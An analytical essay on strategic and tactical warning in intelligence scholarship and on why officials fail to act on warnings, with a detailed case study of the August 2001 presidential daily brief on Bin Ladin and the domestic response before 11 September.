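# Strategic and tactical warning, and why officials often do not act on warnings

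## What strategic and tactical warning are

In intelligence, a warning is a message about a threat, given to someone with the authority to act on it while action can still help. Intelligence scholars usually sort warnings into two kinds. Strategic warning is broad notice that a threat is emerging, or changing in level or character, early enough to inform decisions about policy, budgets and readiness. Tactical warning is notice of a particular attack or incident, with enough detail about the actor, place, time or method for forces already in place to act. For example, a report that a terrorist movement has become more likely to strike inside the country is strategic warning, while a report that four named men plan to bomb a particular station on Friday is tactical warning.

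Officials who can order a response often receive strategic warning and do little with it. In the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, US intelligence told policymakers clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the country was becoming more likely, according to *Strategic Warning* (2003), a paper by the CIA analyst Jack Davis for the agency's Sherman Kent Center. Intelligence scholars have long disagreed about whether officials are more likely to act on more detailed warning. Their debate is harder to follow because they do not all mean the same thing by "strategic" and "tactical".

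### What services do when they warn

Most intelligence reporting keeps its readers informed. A warning has a further purpose, which is to bring someone to a decision.

To produce warnings, analysts list what a hostile state would probably have to do before an attack, such as moving troops to a border or stockpiling supplies, and then watch for those things. Each item is an indicator, an observable event that analysts expect to occur before a threat materialises. Cynthia Grabo, who had spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, stresses in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* that a sighting is only a hint of what may come. She writes that services nearly always issue a series of reports and estimates, which may grow more definite as the danger grows, rather than one clear alarm when they suddenly learn the date. The latest reports do not make the best warnings,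 because most crises begin long before they become acute. An analyst who remembers odd events from months earlier often understands the situation better than the officer on watch that night. The signs may even become less frequent just before an attack.

Grabo was mainly concerned with attack by a foreign army. By the time she wrote, officials also expected warning of political upheavals such as the Iranian revolution, economic shocks such as the 1973 oil crisis, and terrorism, which she thought might be the hardest to warn of.

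*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, draws on decades of manuals and scholarship and on consultations with practitioners. Johnathan Proctor, who works on warning for the US Joint Staff, found that intelligence warnings go to a few senior people with the legal or organisational power to direct a response, from the president down to military commanders, while alerts about storms or epidemics go to the public. He also found that most analysts look for the most likely outcome, whereas warning analysts consider what could happen, including unlikely events.

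Experts disagree about what makes a warning successful. Grabo considers a warning useless if the analyst never conveys it, and she thinks the official must know he has been warned and trust the source enough to act. This view is common in the older literature, and Proctor suspects that fear of a Soviet attack shaped it. Most of the serving practitioners he consulted asked only that a warning prompt a decision, even a decision to do nothing. Their reason is partly constitutional. Western intelligence services try to stay out of policy, and a service that counts itself successful only when officials act comes close to lobbying them.

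Warning became a discipline of its own in the United States after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, according to Proctor, who says its aim was to make sure that nothing so dramatic ever surprised American leaders again. In *Born to Warn*, an essay for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence in London, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School attribute the creation of the CIA to Pearl Harbor, and the creation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to the September 11 attacks of 2001.

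Grabo, who was there for most of these events, gives a slightly different chronology. She dates the start of specialised warning work to the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin led small, informal groups to compile the first indicator lists. The main expansion came after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, which caught the agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks a committee drawn from several agencies, soon known as the Watch Committee, was meeting weekly to review the signs of war, and it continued for 25 years. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Pearl Harbor gave Americans the motive for warning work, and the crises in Berlin and Korea led them to assign staff to it and make it routine.

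### Where authors draw the line

The oldest way to separate strategic from tactical warning is by how much time remains before an attack. In Grabo's monograph, tactical warning means that an attack is under way, or so close that the attacking forces are in motion or beyond recall. It goes to military commanders, who have almost no time to move anything. Strategic warning is any warning early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures. Proctor traces this usage to the Cold War problem of Soviet missiles and bombers, where "tactical" could mean that the weapons were already in the air. The level of detail doesn't matter in Grabo's scheme, so if an intelligence service learns the exact date and target of an attack two months ahead, that is still strategic warning. Grabo's earlier *Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, which Proctor quotes, defines strategic warning more narrowly, as the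 judgment that an enemy has decided, or probably decided, to use force.

In a 2003 paper, Jack Davis distinguishes tactical from strategic warning by how specific they are. Tactical warning concerns a particular incident, and analysts look for evidence of the perpetrator, target, timing and method. Strategic warning concerns changes in how likely an enemy is to strike, or in the means it could use. It gives a general picture, based mostly on inference, well before there are signs of any particular incident. Davis compares an official responding to strategic warning to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come, but can still put up lights, fit better locks, install an alarm and, if the neighbourhood gets worse, join a patrol. These precautions cost money, the burglar may never come, and the rest of the household may laugh at the homeowner.

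Davis adds that good strategic warning supports tactical warning by persuading a government to pay for the people and equipment that later detect particular plots, and to have a response ready when they do. He calls his distinction between the two clear "even if arbitrary", and that description seems to fit the other proposed distinctions too.

A 1974 primer for the Defense Intelligence School, the forerunner of the National Intelligence University, distinguished strategic from tactical warning by who receives it rather than by time or detail, so the same warning could be either. In its model, which Proctor reproduces, warning is strategic when it goes to the president for a decision on national policy, and tactical when it goes to a military commander who must respond.

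Other authors fix a horizon in months. Gentry and Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), one of the two standard works on the subject, treat strategic warning as long-range analysis that alerts senior leaders to threats and opportunities requiring action. According to Proctor, they place its horizon between six months and two years. Such a window has a practical basis. Gilmour, writing from experience in Canada's national security community, says in *Does Canada Have Anything in the Way of a Strategic Warning Intelligence Culture* that officials need enough time to prepare a policy but will set aside a problem that is fifteen years away. The window is hard to reconcile with Gentry and Gordon's full definition, which Gilmour quotes, because the definition also covers events that are "actually impending", and an impending event is surely less than six months off.

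Official definitions have also changed. The Cipher Brief's *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, a review of Gentry and Gordon's book, notes that the American definition of strategic warning expanded beyond the Soviet Union, and criticizes the book for not properly explaining why. More recently, the Pentagon's Defense Warning Network added a middle category. Its 2017 handbook puts strategic warning months to years ahead, "operational" warning days to weeks ahead, and tactical warning only hours ahead.

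The same warning can be strategic under one definition and tactical under another. Suppose that in March an intelligence service tells the president that a named group will bomb a named embassy in April. For Grabo this is strategic warning, since a month is long enough to take countermeasures. For Davis it is tactical, since it concerns one incident and gives the target. Under the 1974 model it is strategic, because the president received it. It falls outside Gentry and Gordon's horizon, and in the Defense Warning Network's handbook it would probably be operational.

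### Was Pearl Harbor a strategic surprise?

In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, Davis (2002) discusses the difficulty of strategic warning and lists the major surprises of the previous decades, which he calls failures to warn effectively. They are Pearl Harbor, the attack on South Korea in 1950, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Iranian revolution of 1979 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

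Ten years later, Robert Haddick classified much the same list of events in Small Wars Journal's *This Week at War* (2012). He took his definitions from a declassified CIA essay of 2003, which from his description appears to be Davis's second paper. By those definitions, he argued, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 2001 were tactical surprises, and Iran and Kuwait were strategic ones.

Haddick judges each case by what the government already knew. American leaders had long known of Japan's ambitions in the Pacific, and the armed forces had been working on a war plan for decades. Leaders had also known about al-Qaeda and were responding to it, though slowly and inadequately. In both cases the government knew about the general danger but not the particular plot. Haddick says that events in Iran and Kuwait, by contrast, unfolded too fast for officials to prepare by starting new programmes, shifting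 resources or forming new alliances.

Davis's 2002 paper gives a better reason for calling Kuwait a strategic surprise than the speed of the invasion, since the attack on Pearl Harbor was fast too. For a year before the invasion, American analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran, a belief so widely shared that they rarely examined it. They had therefore misjudged the general danger, and no amount of detail about tank movements would have fully corrected that error. Something similar seems to have happened with Iran. Proctor cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose study of the CIA's performance before the fall of the Shah found that analysts had grown used to a slowly worsening situation.

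Davis does not say which kind of surprise each event on his list was, so any explanation of why Pearl Harbor is there involves some guesswork. But his paper ends by reporting, with evident sympathy, a standard that a working group on intelligence reform proposed in 1996. The group judged the warning process primarily by whether the country had been at an appropriate level of readiness, and only secondarily by whether anyone had been surprised. By that standard, a government that has a war plan and expects a war can still fail. It makes sense to read Davis's list as occasions when the United States was not ready, and Haddick's division as a statement of which information was missing. Haddick notes that some people would call Pearl Harbor strategic because of the size of the disaster. He rightly rejects that cruder criterion, because the damage an attack does is no guide to what anyone could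 have known beforehand.

The result would be different again under Grabo's definition, which is based on timing. If no convincing warning reached the commanders in Hawaii while they could still have moved ships and aircraft, they lacked strategic warning in her sense, even if the only missing facts were the time and place of the attack.

The attacks of 2001 are easier to classify, since most of these authors agree that they were a tactical surprise. Gilmour reports that Gentry and Gordon see no failure of strategic warning, because the agencies said repeatedly that an attack was coming, though they could not say when or where. Davis also accepts that the attack was a tactical surprise, but says that whether strategic warning failed too depends largely on the standard one uses. A warning could be counted as successful once officials believe it, or only once they act on it.

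### When officials have the warning and do not act

Davis concluded that in 2001 the intelligence services gave strategic warning, and officials received and believed it, but the government did not take protective measures on the scale of the danger. This is called the warning-response gap, in which a service issues a warning and officials receive it, but no adequate action follows. It differs from a failure to see the threat, and better spying would not necessarily fix it.

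Grønning and Stenslie built this difference into *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a casebook of 16 short studies they edited in 2024. Proctor (2025) describes their scheme in a review of the same title. They regard warning as a joint venture between intelligence services and officials. In a Type A failure, the service fails to detect the threat or to warn officials of it. In a Type B failure, the service warns officials, but they do not act. The editors object to the habit of blaming intelligence services for every failure. Henry Kissinger is said to have told an analyst, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." On that view, nearly every Type B failure becomes a Type A failure, because the service should have been more persuasive. Grønning and Stenslie accept that services must persuade, but Proctor reads them as saying that this duty has limits.

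Their essay for the King's Centre has examples that seem to fit each type. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's intelligence services collected signs of the preparations but misread them, and the head of military intelligence later said they had failed to warn. That looks like Type A. When COVID-19 began to spread in China, American leaders mistrusted their own intelligence services and ignored their reports, which looks like Type B. A single disaster can involve both types. In 2001 nobody reported the date and place of the plot, a Type A failure of tactical warning, and officials did too little with the general warning they had, a Type B failure of strategic warning. People who argue about whether 2001 was "an intelligence failure" are often talking about different failures.

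The word "adequate" in the definition of the gap is hard to interpret. In KCSI's essay, Grønning and Stenslie allow that an official who considers a warning and deliberately decides against countermeasures has responded to it. An official who judged the danger tolerable therefore differs from one who never got round to considering it, although the two are hard to tell apart from outside. A response also does not have to succeed to be adequate. American and British officials answered the warnings of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 with measures to deter Moscow and prepare Kyiv, and the editors do not count the case as a failure of warning, even though the invasion went ahead.

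The known cases of officials not acting on warnings are mostly ones that ended badly, because inquiries follow disasters. If officials ignore a warning and no attack follows, the episode is recorded as a false alarm. The known cases therefore probably make inaction look more foolish than it usually was. A false alarm can occur because the enemy never planned an attack or because the response deterred the enemy, so a successful response can look like a waste of money, as Grønning and Stenslie point out.

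### Proctor's case against the two terms

In his 2024 monograph, Proctor recommends phasing out "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" as categories. He would keep the adjectives for loose use, as when a manager tells an analyst to think more strategically.

Proctor's first complaint, which the invented embassy message illustrates, is that there has never been an agreed line between strategic and tactical warning. But he thinks the terms would do harm even if there were one, because of how organisations use them. If strategic warning covers threats between six months and two years away, an office responsible for it can decline a problem by judging that it is five months away. Responsibility can also be lost when a long-term danger becomes immediate and has to pass from one team to another. Haddick had seen something similar in the record of 2001, writing that the government did not fully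 appreciate that al-Qaeda had changed from a strategic warning problem into a tactical one. "Strategic" also sounds more important than "tactical", which encourages people to neglect tactical work. Proctor concedes that the prestige of the word "strategic" can help to win staff and money for warning.

Fixed periods are also a poor basis for the distinction because threats develop at different speeds. An army may take months to prepare an attack, whereas responding to a new technology may require research and budgets years in advance. Whether a warning is timely depends on how quickly the threat develops and when officials must decide. Proctor adds that presidents sometimes need very short-term warning and military planners sometimes need long-term warning, so sorting warnings by recipient does not work either.

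Proctor proposes replacing strategic and tactical warning with four functions, based on the ways a government can be surprised. Exploratory warning is the search for threats that nobody has thought of or that everyone has underrated, and it informs strategy and the allocation of resources. Transition warning tracks a known threat, usually with indicators, as it moves from possible to probable, and helps officials decide when to start carrying out their plans. Dynamic warning takes place during a crisis, when the exact time and place matter and analysts must revise their judgments quickly. Explicit warning means telling the right person, clearly and persuasively, that there is a danger, and it goes on alongside the other three. It is meant to prevent what Proctor calls "surprise despite warning", a phrase he borrows from the political scientist Richard Betts. It depends on trust and on receptivity,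 an official's readiness to believe a warning and consider acting on it.

Proctor's scheme improves on the old pair in at least one respect, because explicit warning makes someone responsible for the step at which a warning reaches an official and is lost. Neither "strategic" nor "tactical" refers to that step. Of the other three functions, exploratory warning is close to Davis's strategic warning, dynamic warning is close to his tactical warning, and transition warning falls between them. Proctor has removed the fixed dates but kept the order from distant and vague to near and detailed, so offices might still quarrel over where transition warning ends.

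Grønning and Stenslie keep the old terms in their casebook, published the same year. The editors define strategic warning as longer-term, broader and often less actionable, and tactical warning as more specific and generally more actionable. Proctor observes in his review that, in practice, the case studies come closest to Davis's distinction between the general danger and the particular incident.

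Grønning and Stenslie keep the terms "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" because they think each kind of warning calls for its own kind of response, with strategic warning requiring a strategic response. In their example, Norway received general warnings that Russia was interested in acquiring sensitive technology by buying companies, and lawmakers gave the government broad powers to intervene in activities that endangered national security. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop the sale of an engine maker, Bergen Engines, to Russian buyers. There was no sale to block when the early warnings came, but officials could change the law. Proctor had proposed retiring the two terms a year before he reviewed the book, yet his review uses both to explain the case. He writes that strategic warning led to the legal framework, which the government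 later used to act on tactical warnings.

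## The August 2001 daily brief on Bin Ladin

On 6 August 2001, 36 days before the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush received a page-and-a-half item from the CIA headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was part of the President's Daily Brief, the classified intelligence summary the CIA prepared each day for the president and a few senior officials. The item has become a standard example of a warning that officials received and did little about. The government declassified it in 2004, and the 9/11 Commission, the official body that investigated the attacks, checked its claims against their sources. Readers can now compare what the president learned with what the agencies knew.

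### Six years of general warnings

US intelligence agencies had expected attacks inside the country for years. In July 1995 they issued a National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism, a formal joint judgement for senior officials. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, says the agencies predicted attacks in the United States and thought the danger would grow over the next several years. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation as vulnerable. They were most worried about loose, shifting groups with access to a worldwide network of training camps. The Commission calls the estimate an excellent summary of what was then known.

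In 1996 and 1997 the agencies learned that Bin Ladin led his own terrorist group, with its own commanders and targets. They left this out when they updated their national estimate on terrorism in 1997. The six-page update mentioned Bin Ladin in three sentences, one of which called him a "terrorist financier", and did not mention al-Qaeda. The agencies completed no other national estimate on terrorism before the September 11 attacks.

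Analysts wrote many shorter pieces. Officials' morning briefings included articles such as "Bin Ladin to Exploit Looser Security During Holidays" in December 1999 and "Bin Ladin's Interest in Biological, Radiological Weapons" in February 2001. But nobody produced a full account of al-Qaeda's strategy, its part in earlier attacks or the scale of the threat. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, recognised this gap in late 2000, and in July 2001 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessment, whose chief started work on 10 September.

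Bill Clinton and Bush both told the Commission that they had understood Bin Ladin was dangerous. The Commission believed them, but doubted that either had grasped how many people he might kill, or how soon. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans by then. In January 2001 Richard Clarke, the counterterrorism coordinator at the National Security Council, told Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, that the government needed to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat". He was still pressing the point on 4 September, when he wrote that one school of thought in effect treated the network as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. If that view was right, he wrote, existing policy might be proportionate. Even Clarke wrote of hundreds of dead, not thousands, when he asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack.

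Officials believed that al-Qaeda would attack again, but they had never settled, or even properly debated, whether the next attack might be on a different scale. This complicates Jack Davis's judgement that they received the strategic warning and believed it.

### The threat reports of spring and summer 2001

Reports of planned attacks multiplied in the spring. The 9/11 Commission titled its chapter on that summer *The System Was Blinking Red*, after Tenet's description of the period. In April and May top officials read reports headed "Bin Ladin Planning Multiple Operations" and "Bin Ladin Network's Plans Advancing". In mid-May an anonymous caller told a US embassy that Bin Ladin's supporters were planning an attack in the United States with high explosives. Within two days the call was the first item on the agenda of the Counterterrorism Security Group, the interagency committee that Clarke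 chaired, but nobody could corroborate the caller's claim.

By late June the agencies were reporting that Bin Ladin's followers expected catastrophic attacks soon. On 22 June the CIA told its station chiefs of a possible suicide attack on an American target within days. On 28 June Clarke wrote to Rice that he and analysts at four agencies thought a major attack was likely in July. Some officials, including Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, questioned the reports. One suspicion was that Bin Ladin was making threats to see how the Americans would react. Tenet replied that the reporting was convincing.

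Officials had particularly feared an attack on the Fourth of July, but none came. In mid-July new reports suggested that Bin Ladin had delayed his plans, perhaps by as much as two months. On 27 July Clarke told Rice that the surge of intelligence about an imminent attack had stopped, but urged her to keep readiness high through August.

Few of these reports gave a time, place, method or target, and most of those that mentioned a place concerned foreign countries such as Saudi Arabia, Israel and Yemen. According to the 9/11 Commission's notes, nearly all the information about threats at home came from human sources, while the information about threats overseas came mainly from intercepted communications, which officials considered more reliable.

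The threat reports from the summer of 2001 may not have concerned the September 11 plot. CIA analysts later reviewed them and could not tell whether they referred to the hijackings, the planned assassination of the Afghan commander Ahmed Shah Massoud, or other operations, according to *Threats and Responses in 2001*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement written before the final report. Not every alarming report from that summer should therefore be counted as a missed warning of September 11.

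### What the president read

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and the CIA decided to write an article on the question. According to the 9/11 Commission, it was the 36th item on Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda in the daily brief that year, and the first devoted to a possible attack in the United States. An analyst at the Counterterrorist Center drafted it from reports from the previous four years and called an FBI analyst for more information.

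She began with Bin Ladin's intentions. He had wanted to attack inside the United States since 1997, and had implied in television interviews in 1997 and 1998 that his followers would imitate Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center. According to a foreign intelligence service, Bin Ladin reacted to the American missile attack on his Afghan base in 1998 by telling his followers that he wanted to strike back in Washington. At about the same time, a member of Egyptian Islamic Jihad, an allied group, told a foreign service that Bin Ladin planned to use the member's access to the United States to mount an attack.

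The brief next reported the account of Ahmed Ressam, whom US officers had caught bringing explosives from Canada in December 1999. Ressam said that attacking Los Angeles airport had been his own idea, but that Bin Ladin's lieutenant Abu Zubaydah had encouraged and helped him. He also said that Bin Ladin knew of the operation and that Abu Zubaydah had been planning his own attack in the United States in 1998. The analyst added that Bin Ladin prepared operations years in advance and that setbacks did not deter him. Bin Ladin's associates had watched the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam as early as 1993, and al-Qaeda bombed both in 1998, even though the authorities had arrested and deported some of the Nairobi cell in 1997.

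The brief then said that al-Qaeda members, including some US citizens, had lived in or visited the United States for years, and that the group apparently had a support structure there that could help with an attack. As evidence, it cited two US citizens convicted over the embassy bombings, a senior member of Egyptian Islamic Jihad who had lived in California in the mid-1990s, and a source's 1998 report that a Bin Ladin cell in New York was recruiting young Muslim Americans.

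She discussed methods of attack and current activity only at the end. The CIA had not been able to corroborate a foreign service's 1998 report that Bin Ladin wanted to hijack an American aircraft to free Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", from a US prison. Nevertheless, she wrote, FBI information since then indicated "patterns of suspicious activity" consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, including recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. The FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations that it considered related to Bin Ladin, and the two agencies were looking into the May telephone call to the US embassy in the United Arab Emirates.

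The item named an actor, an intention and a country, and mentioned hijacking and explosives as possible methods. It gave no date or definite target, and did not name anyone then in the country preparing an attack. The analyst described hijacking as a way to win the release of prisoners and did not raise the possibility of using an aircraft as a weapon. She also did not recommend any action, which was normal. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the CIA may not make policy recommendations to the president.

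Most of the material was old. The White House (2004) told reporters on the day it released the text that 14 of the brief's 17 sentences were historical, one was about the FBI's investigations, and only two, on the New York surveillance and the telephone call, concerned recent events that might point to an attack.

The Commission found most of the weaknesses in those few recent lines. The "patterns of suspicious activity" were the CIA analyst's inference rather than something FBI investigators had observed. According to the White House, she had connected the general rise in threats with a warning of retaliation and the photographing of federal buildings in New York. The warning came from one of the men on trial for the embassy bombings, who had told the FBI that Bin Ladin would retaliate if the court convicted them, which it did in late May. The only source who mentioned a hijacking that summer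 was a man who walked into an FBI office, and the FBI judged that he had made up his story.

White House officials told reporters that the photographers were tourists. But according to the 9/11 Commission, the man with the camera had an appointment in one of the buildings about his citizenship application, and he said he was taking pictures for a co-worker in Indiana. The co-worker, who turned out to have forged identity documents, fled when he heard that the FBI was asking about him. Agents never found him or learned who he was, and they closed the case in 2003 because they could not connect either man to terrorism. The evidence of surveillance was weak, but the FBI had not shown that the photography was innocent.

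The figure of 70 investigations was badly inflated. It included investigations of fund-raising, and the FBI had counted each person in an investigation separately. One of the 70 concerned a dead man, four concerned people who had long been in custody, and the FBI had closed eight others well before August. An FBI analyst had checked a draft of the item, but the CIA added the figure afterwards and she did not see the final version.

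The error about suspicious activity would have made an attack look closer than the evidence justified, while the error about the 70 investigations would have made it look as if the FBI had the problem under control. Bush later told the Commission that he had found the number of investigations heartening.

### Was the warning historical or current?

Bush told the 9/11 Commission that the item on Bin Ladin was historical and that he already knew of the danger from al-Qaeda that it described. When the item became public, he said that the question had been who would attack, when, where and with what. Rice had already called it "very vague" and "mostly historical". The National Security Archive notes that she described it at some length in a May 2002 press briefing without mentioning its title.

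Two CIA analysts who helped prepare the brief disagreed. They told the Commission they had seen it as a chance to convey their view that the threat of an attack in the United States was current and serious. When the text came out, The New York Times similarly argued that it identified who would attack, hinted at what they would do and pointed towards where.

Bush's reading has support from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). On 7 August the CIA published a version of the item in the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief, a similar summary with a wider readership. The DIA twice refused to endorse that version, according to oredigger61's *9-11*, an essay by a former staff member of the congressional inquiry into the attacks. DIA supervisors told the inquiry that the article was only a historical summary and that its title did not match its content. The supervisors were intelligence professionals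 with no obvious motive to play down a warning, but they saw a version without the FBI material and might have judged the president's copy differently.

Both readings of the item seem defensible. Bush was right that most of the evidence was old, and the analysts had a good argument for drawing a conclusion about the present from it. If al-Qaeda could spend five years preparing to bomb an embassy, reports from 1998 that Bin Ladin wanted to strike Washington were not out of date in 2001. But apart from the title, nothing in the item stated plainly that the threat was current and serious. The line about planning years in advance came closest, and the president had to work out why it mattered.

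Bush was also asking for tactical warning in Davis's sense, but the CIA had given him strategic warning. By his standard, a strategic warning would probably never call for action.

The item also competed with many others for Bush's attention. Each daily brief contained six to eight articles, and the former staff member estimates that about one in 35 of the articles Bush received before the attacks concerned Bin Ladin. The wider-circulation brief covered China most that year, after Chinese forces detained the crew of an American reconnaissance aircraft in April. The essay concludes that the agencies did not brief the president about Bin Ladin consistently. That seems too strong, since the same estimate implies about one article a week, which is a lot for one terrorist leader. Repetition may have been the greater problem. By May, according to the White House, Bush had heard so often about al-Qaeda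 operatives in one country or another that he told Rice he was tired of "swatting at flies", and she promised him a comprehensive strategy.

### What officials did, and what they left undone

The item did not lead Clarke's group or any other part of the National Security Council to meet about a possible attack in the United States. Bush did not recall discussing it with the attorney general, John Ashcroft. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an al-Qaeda attack in the country again before September 11. Tenet visited Bush in Texas on 17 August and took part in briefings from the end of the month, but he did not remember any conversation about the domestic threat.

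Ashcroft did not receive the president's brief at the time. The more widely circulated summary he did receive repeated the alarming title but left out the hijackings, the surveillance in New York, the call to the embassy and the 70 investigations. A senior CIA official later told the Commission that these details were left out because the agency wanted to protect ongoing investigations, the FBI had supplied the material only orally, and there were no clear rules on what the summary could contain.

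White House officials defended the lack of new measures by telling reporters that the administration had been at "battle stations" for months, that the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued numerous warnings, and that by August the expected attack seemed to have been put off. Their account is fair with regard to action overseas. In June US Central Command had put troops in six countries on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet had left port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen had closed. The CIA had asked about 20 foreign services to detain or harass al-Qaeda members, and governments in several countries made arrests.

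Much less had happened at home. On 5 July Clarke met officials from domestic agencies, including the FAA, the Coast Guard, Customs and the immigration service. The CIA briefed them mainly on threats abroad. Those present remembered being told not to pass the information on. They took this to mean that they could tell their superiors but not send advisories to their field offices. A National Security Council official remembered asking them to do what they could within the classification rules. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share with field offices, but never received one.

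In April the FBI told its offices to watch for information on Sunni extremism, but did not mention a threat inside the country. In July it told police it had no credible information about an attack in the United States, though it could not rule one out. On 19 July Thomas Pickard, its acting director, told the heads of field offices to have evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to look for plots. Rice believed the FBI had told all 56 field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists, but the FBI could find no record of such an order. Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing what was necessary, and later admitted that this had been a dangerous assumption. Pickard claimed that Ashcroft had said he did not want to hear any more about the threats. Ashcroft denied it, and the Commission could not establish who was right.

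In its warnings, the FAA mostly urged airlines to be alert. Of the 27 security briefings it gave them between May and September, two covered hijacking, and both were about hijackings overseas. It had told airlines in a presentation that a suicide hijacking was possible but that, fortunately, there was no sign of any group considering one. It did not tighten security at checkpoints or on board aircraft.

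The Commission concluded that the domestic agencies never mobilised, because they had no direction and no plan. One of Clarke's staff said that American agencies overseas, which had dealt with such threats before, had a "playbook", but the domestic agencies had none and nobody told them to write one. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it, because the foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks abroad and the domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of cells already established in the country. Clarke, by contrast, wrote to Rice four days after the attacks that the domestic agencies had known that his group expected a major attack and that it could come in the United States.

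The Commission attributes the difference between the responses at home and abroad partly to the vagueness of the domestic threats, and the embassy in Yemen did close after a threat against it. But many of the warnings about targets abroad were vague too, and troops in six countries went on alert without knowing when or where an attack would come. The contrast therefore does not prove that officials act on specific warnings and ignore general ones. The agencies overseas had somewhat more detail, sources they trusted more, and plans they could put into effect at once. The events of one summer are not enough to determine how much each of these contributed.

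### The millennium alert

The U.S. government had reacted more strongly to a threat less than two years earlier. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004) describes how, on 30 November 1999, Jordanian intelligence intercepted a call in which Abu Zubaydah told a Palestinian extremist, "The time for training is over." Jordanian police arrested 16 people and found detonators, forged passports and 71 drums of acids. The group had planned to attack a hotel, border crossings and holy sites when they would be full of tourists. Two of the men involved had connections to the United States, and one of them had worked as a cab driver in Boston.

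The CIA warned that more attacks would probably follow around the new year. Senior officials met on 8 December and asked Clarke's group for a plan. The CIA worked with foreign services to arrest or watch suspects. At home, the FBI alerted its field offices, but Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, saw no need for a public alarm.

On 14 December customs inspectors at Port Angeles, in Washington state, noticed a nervous driver coming off the ferry from Canada. The driver, Ressam, had explosives and timing devices in the spare-tyre well of his car. After his arrest, the FBI requested more national security wiretaps than ever before. Berger recalled that the principals (the heads of the main departments and agencies) met constantly, and Clarke's group met daily. Senior officials followed individual investigations themselves. FBI officials, who normally kept case details to themselves,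 shared them in person. Berger thought they found it hard to hold back in front of cabinet members. On Christmas Day he visited the FBI and the CIA to encourage exhausted staff, according to the 9/11 Commission's staff statement.

The arrest gave officials a suspect, a car full of explosives and a trail of associates in Montreal and Brooklyn for the FBI to follow up. But investigators first guessed that the target was in Seattle, and learned about the Los Angeles plan only when they re-examined evidence in 2000. Officials evidently did not need a complete tactical warning to act, as long as they had something concrete to investigate. They also had a date in mind, which made it easier to keep up an exhausting effort for a few weeks. In August 2001, by contrast, the agencies advised that the threat would probably continue indefinitely.

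The alert is better evidence of what moves officials to act than of what prevents attacks. The 9/11 Commission found that the alert had apparently played no part in Ressam's arrest, since the inspector who referred him for a search credited her training and experience. On 3 January 2000, al-Qaeda tried to bomb a US warship in Yemen but failed because the attackers' overloaded boat sank. That same month, the CIA lost track of two al-Qaeda operatives, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, in Bangkok. They flew to Los Angeles on 15 January, and in 2001 they helped hijack one of the 11 September aircraft.

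In late May 2001, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center rated the threat 7 on a scale of 10, compared with 8 at the millennium, and the reports became more urgent after that. Officials in 2001 therefore did not simply see less danger than their predecessors had.

### What the late leads would have added

In the summer of 2001 the FBI and the CIA found several concrete leads in the United States. On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested in a memo to headquarters that Bin Ladin might be sending students to American flight schools. He asked headquarters to list the schools, contact them, discuss the idea with intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. Managers at headquarters did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the New York office, which also received it, took no action.

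On 15 August the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The immigration service arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agent on the case suspected Moussaoui was planning a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters did not think there was enough evidence for a warrant. Tenet heard about the case on 23 August in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no connection to al-Qaeda, considered it the FBI's case and did not mention it to the White House.

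Meanwhile an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA had been going through old cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi, partly in her free time. On 21 August she found that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January 2000, and the next day the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July. A colleague sent the New York office a request to find Mihdhar, but marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days. The office assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

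Most of this came too late for the item of 6 August. The Phoenix memo and the cables on the two men's travel existed by then, but Moussaoui's case had not begun and nobody had yet realised that Mihdhar was back. At the end of August, however, someone who had seen all the files could have written a much stronger follow-up. Bush would have learned that two men linked to a suspect in the USS Cole bombing had entered the country and might still be there, that the FBI was holding a man who had trained on a 747 simulator, and that an agent in another state was worried about extremists at flying schools. The CIA could have added a June report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was in fact organising the plot, was recruiting people to join colleagues already in the United States.

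Bush would still not have had a date or target, but he would have had named people to look for, and the warning about hijacking would have rested on better evidence than an uncorroborated report from 1998. He told the Commission that if his advisers had informed him of a cell in the United States, they would have moved to deal with it. He said this after the attacks, when he had a strong motive to believe it, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done.

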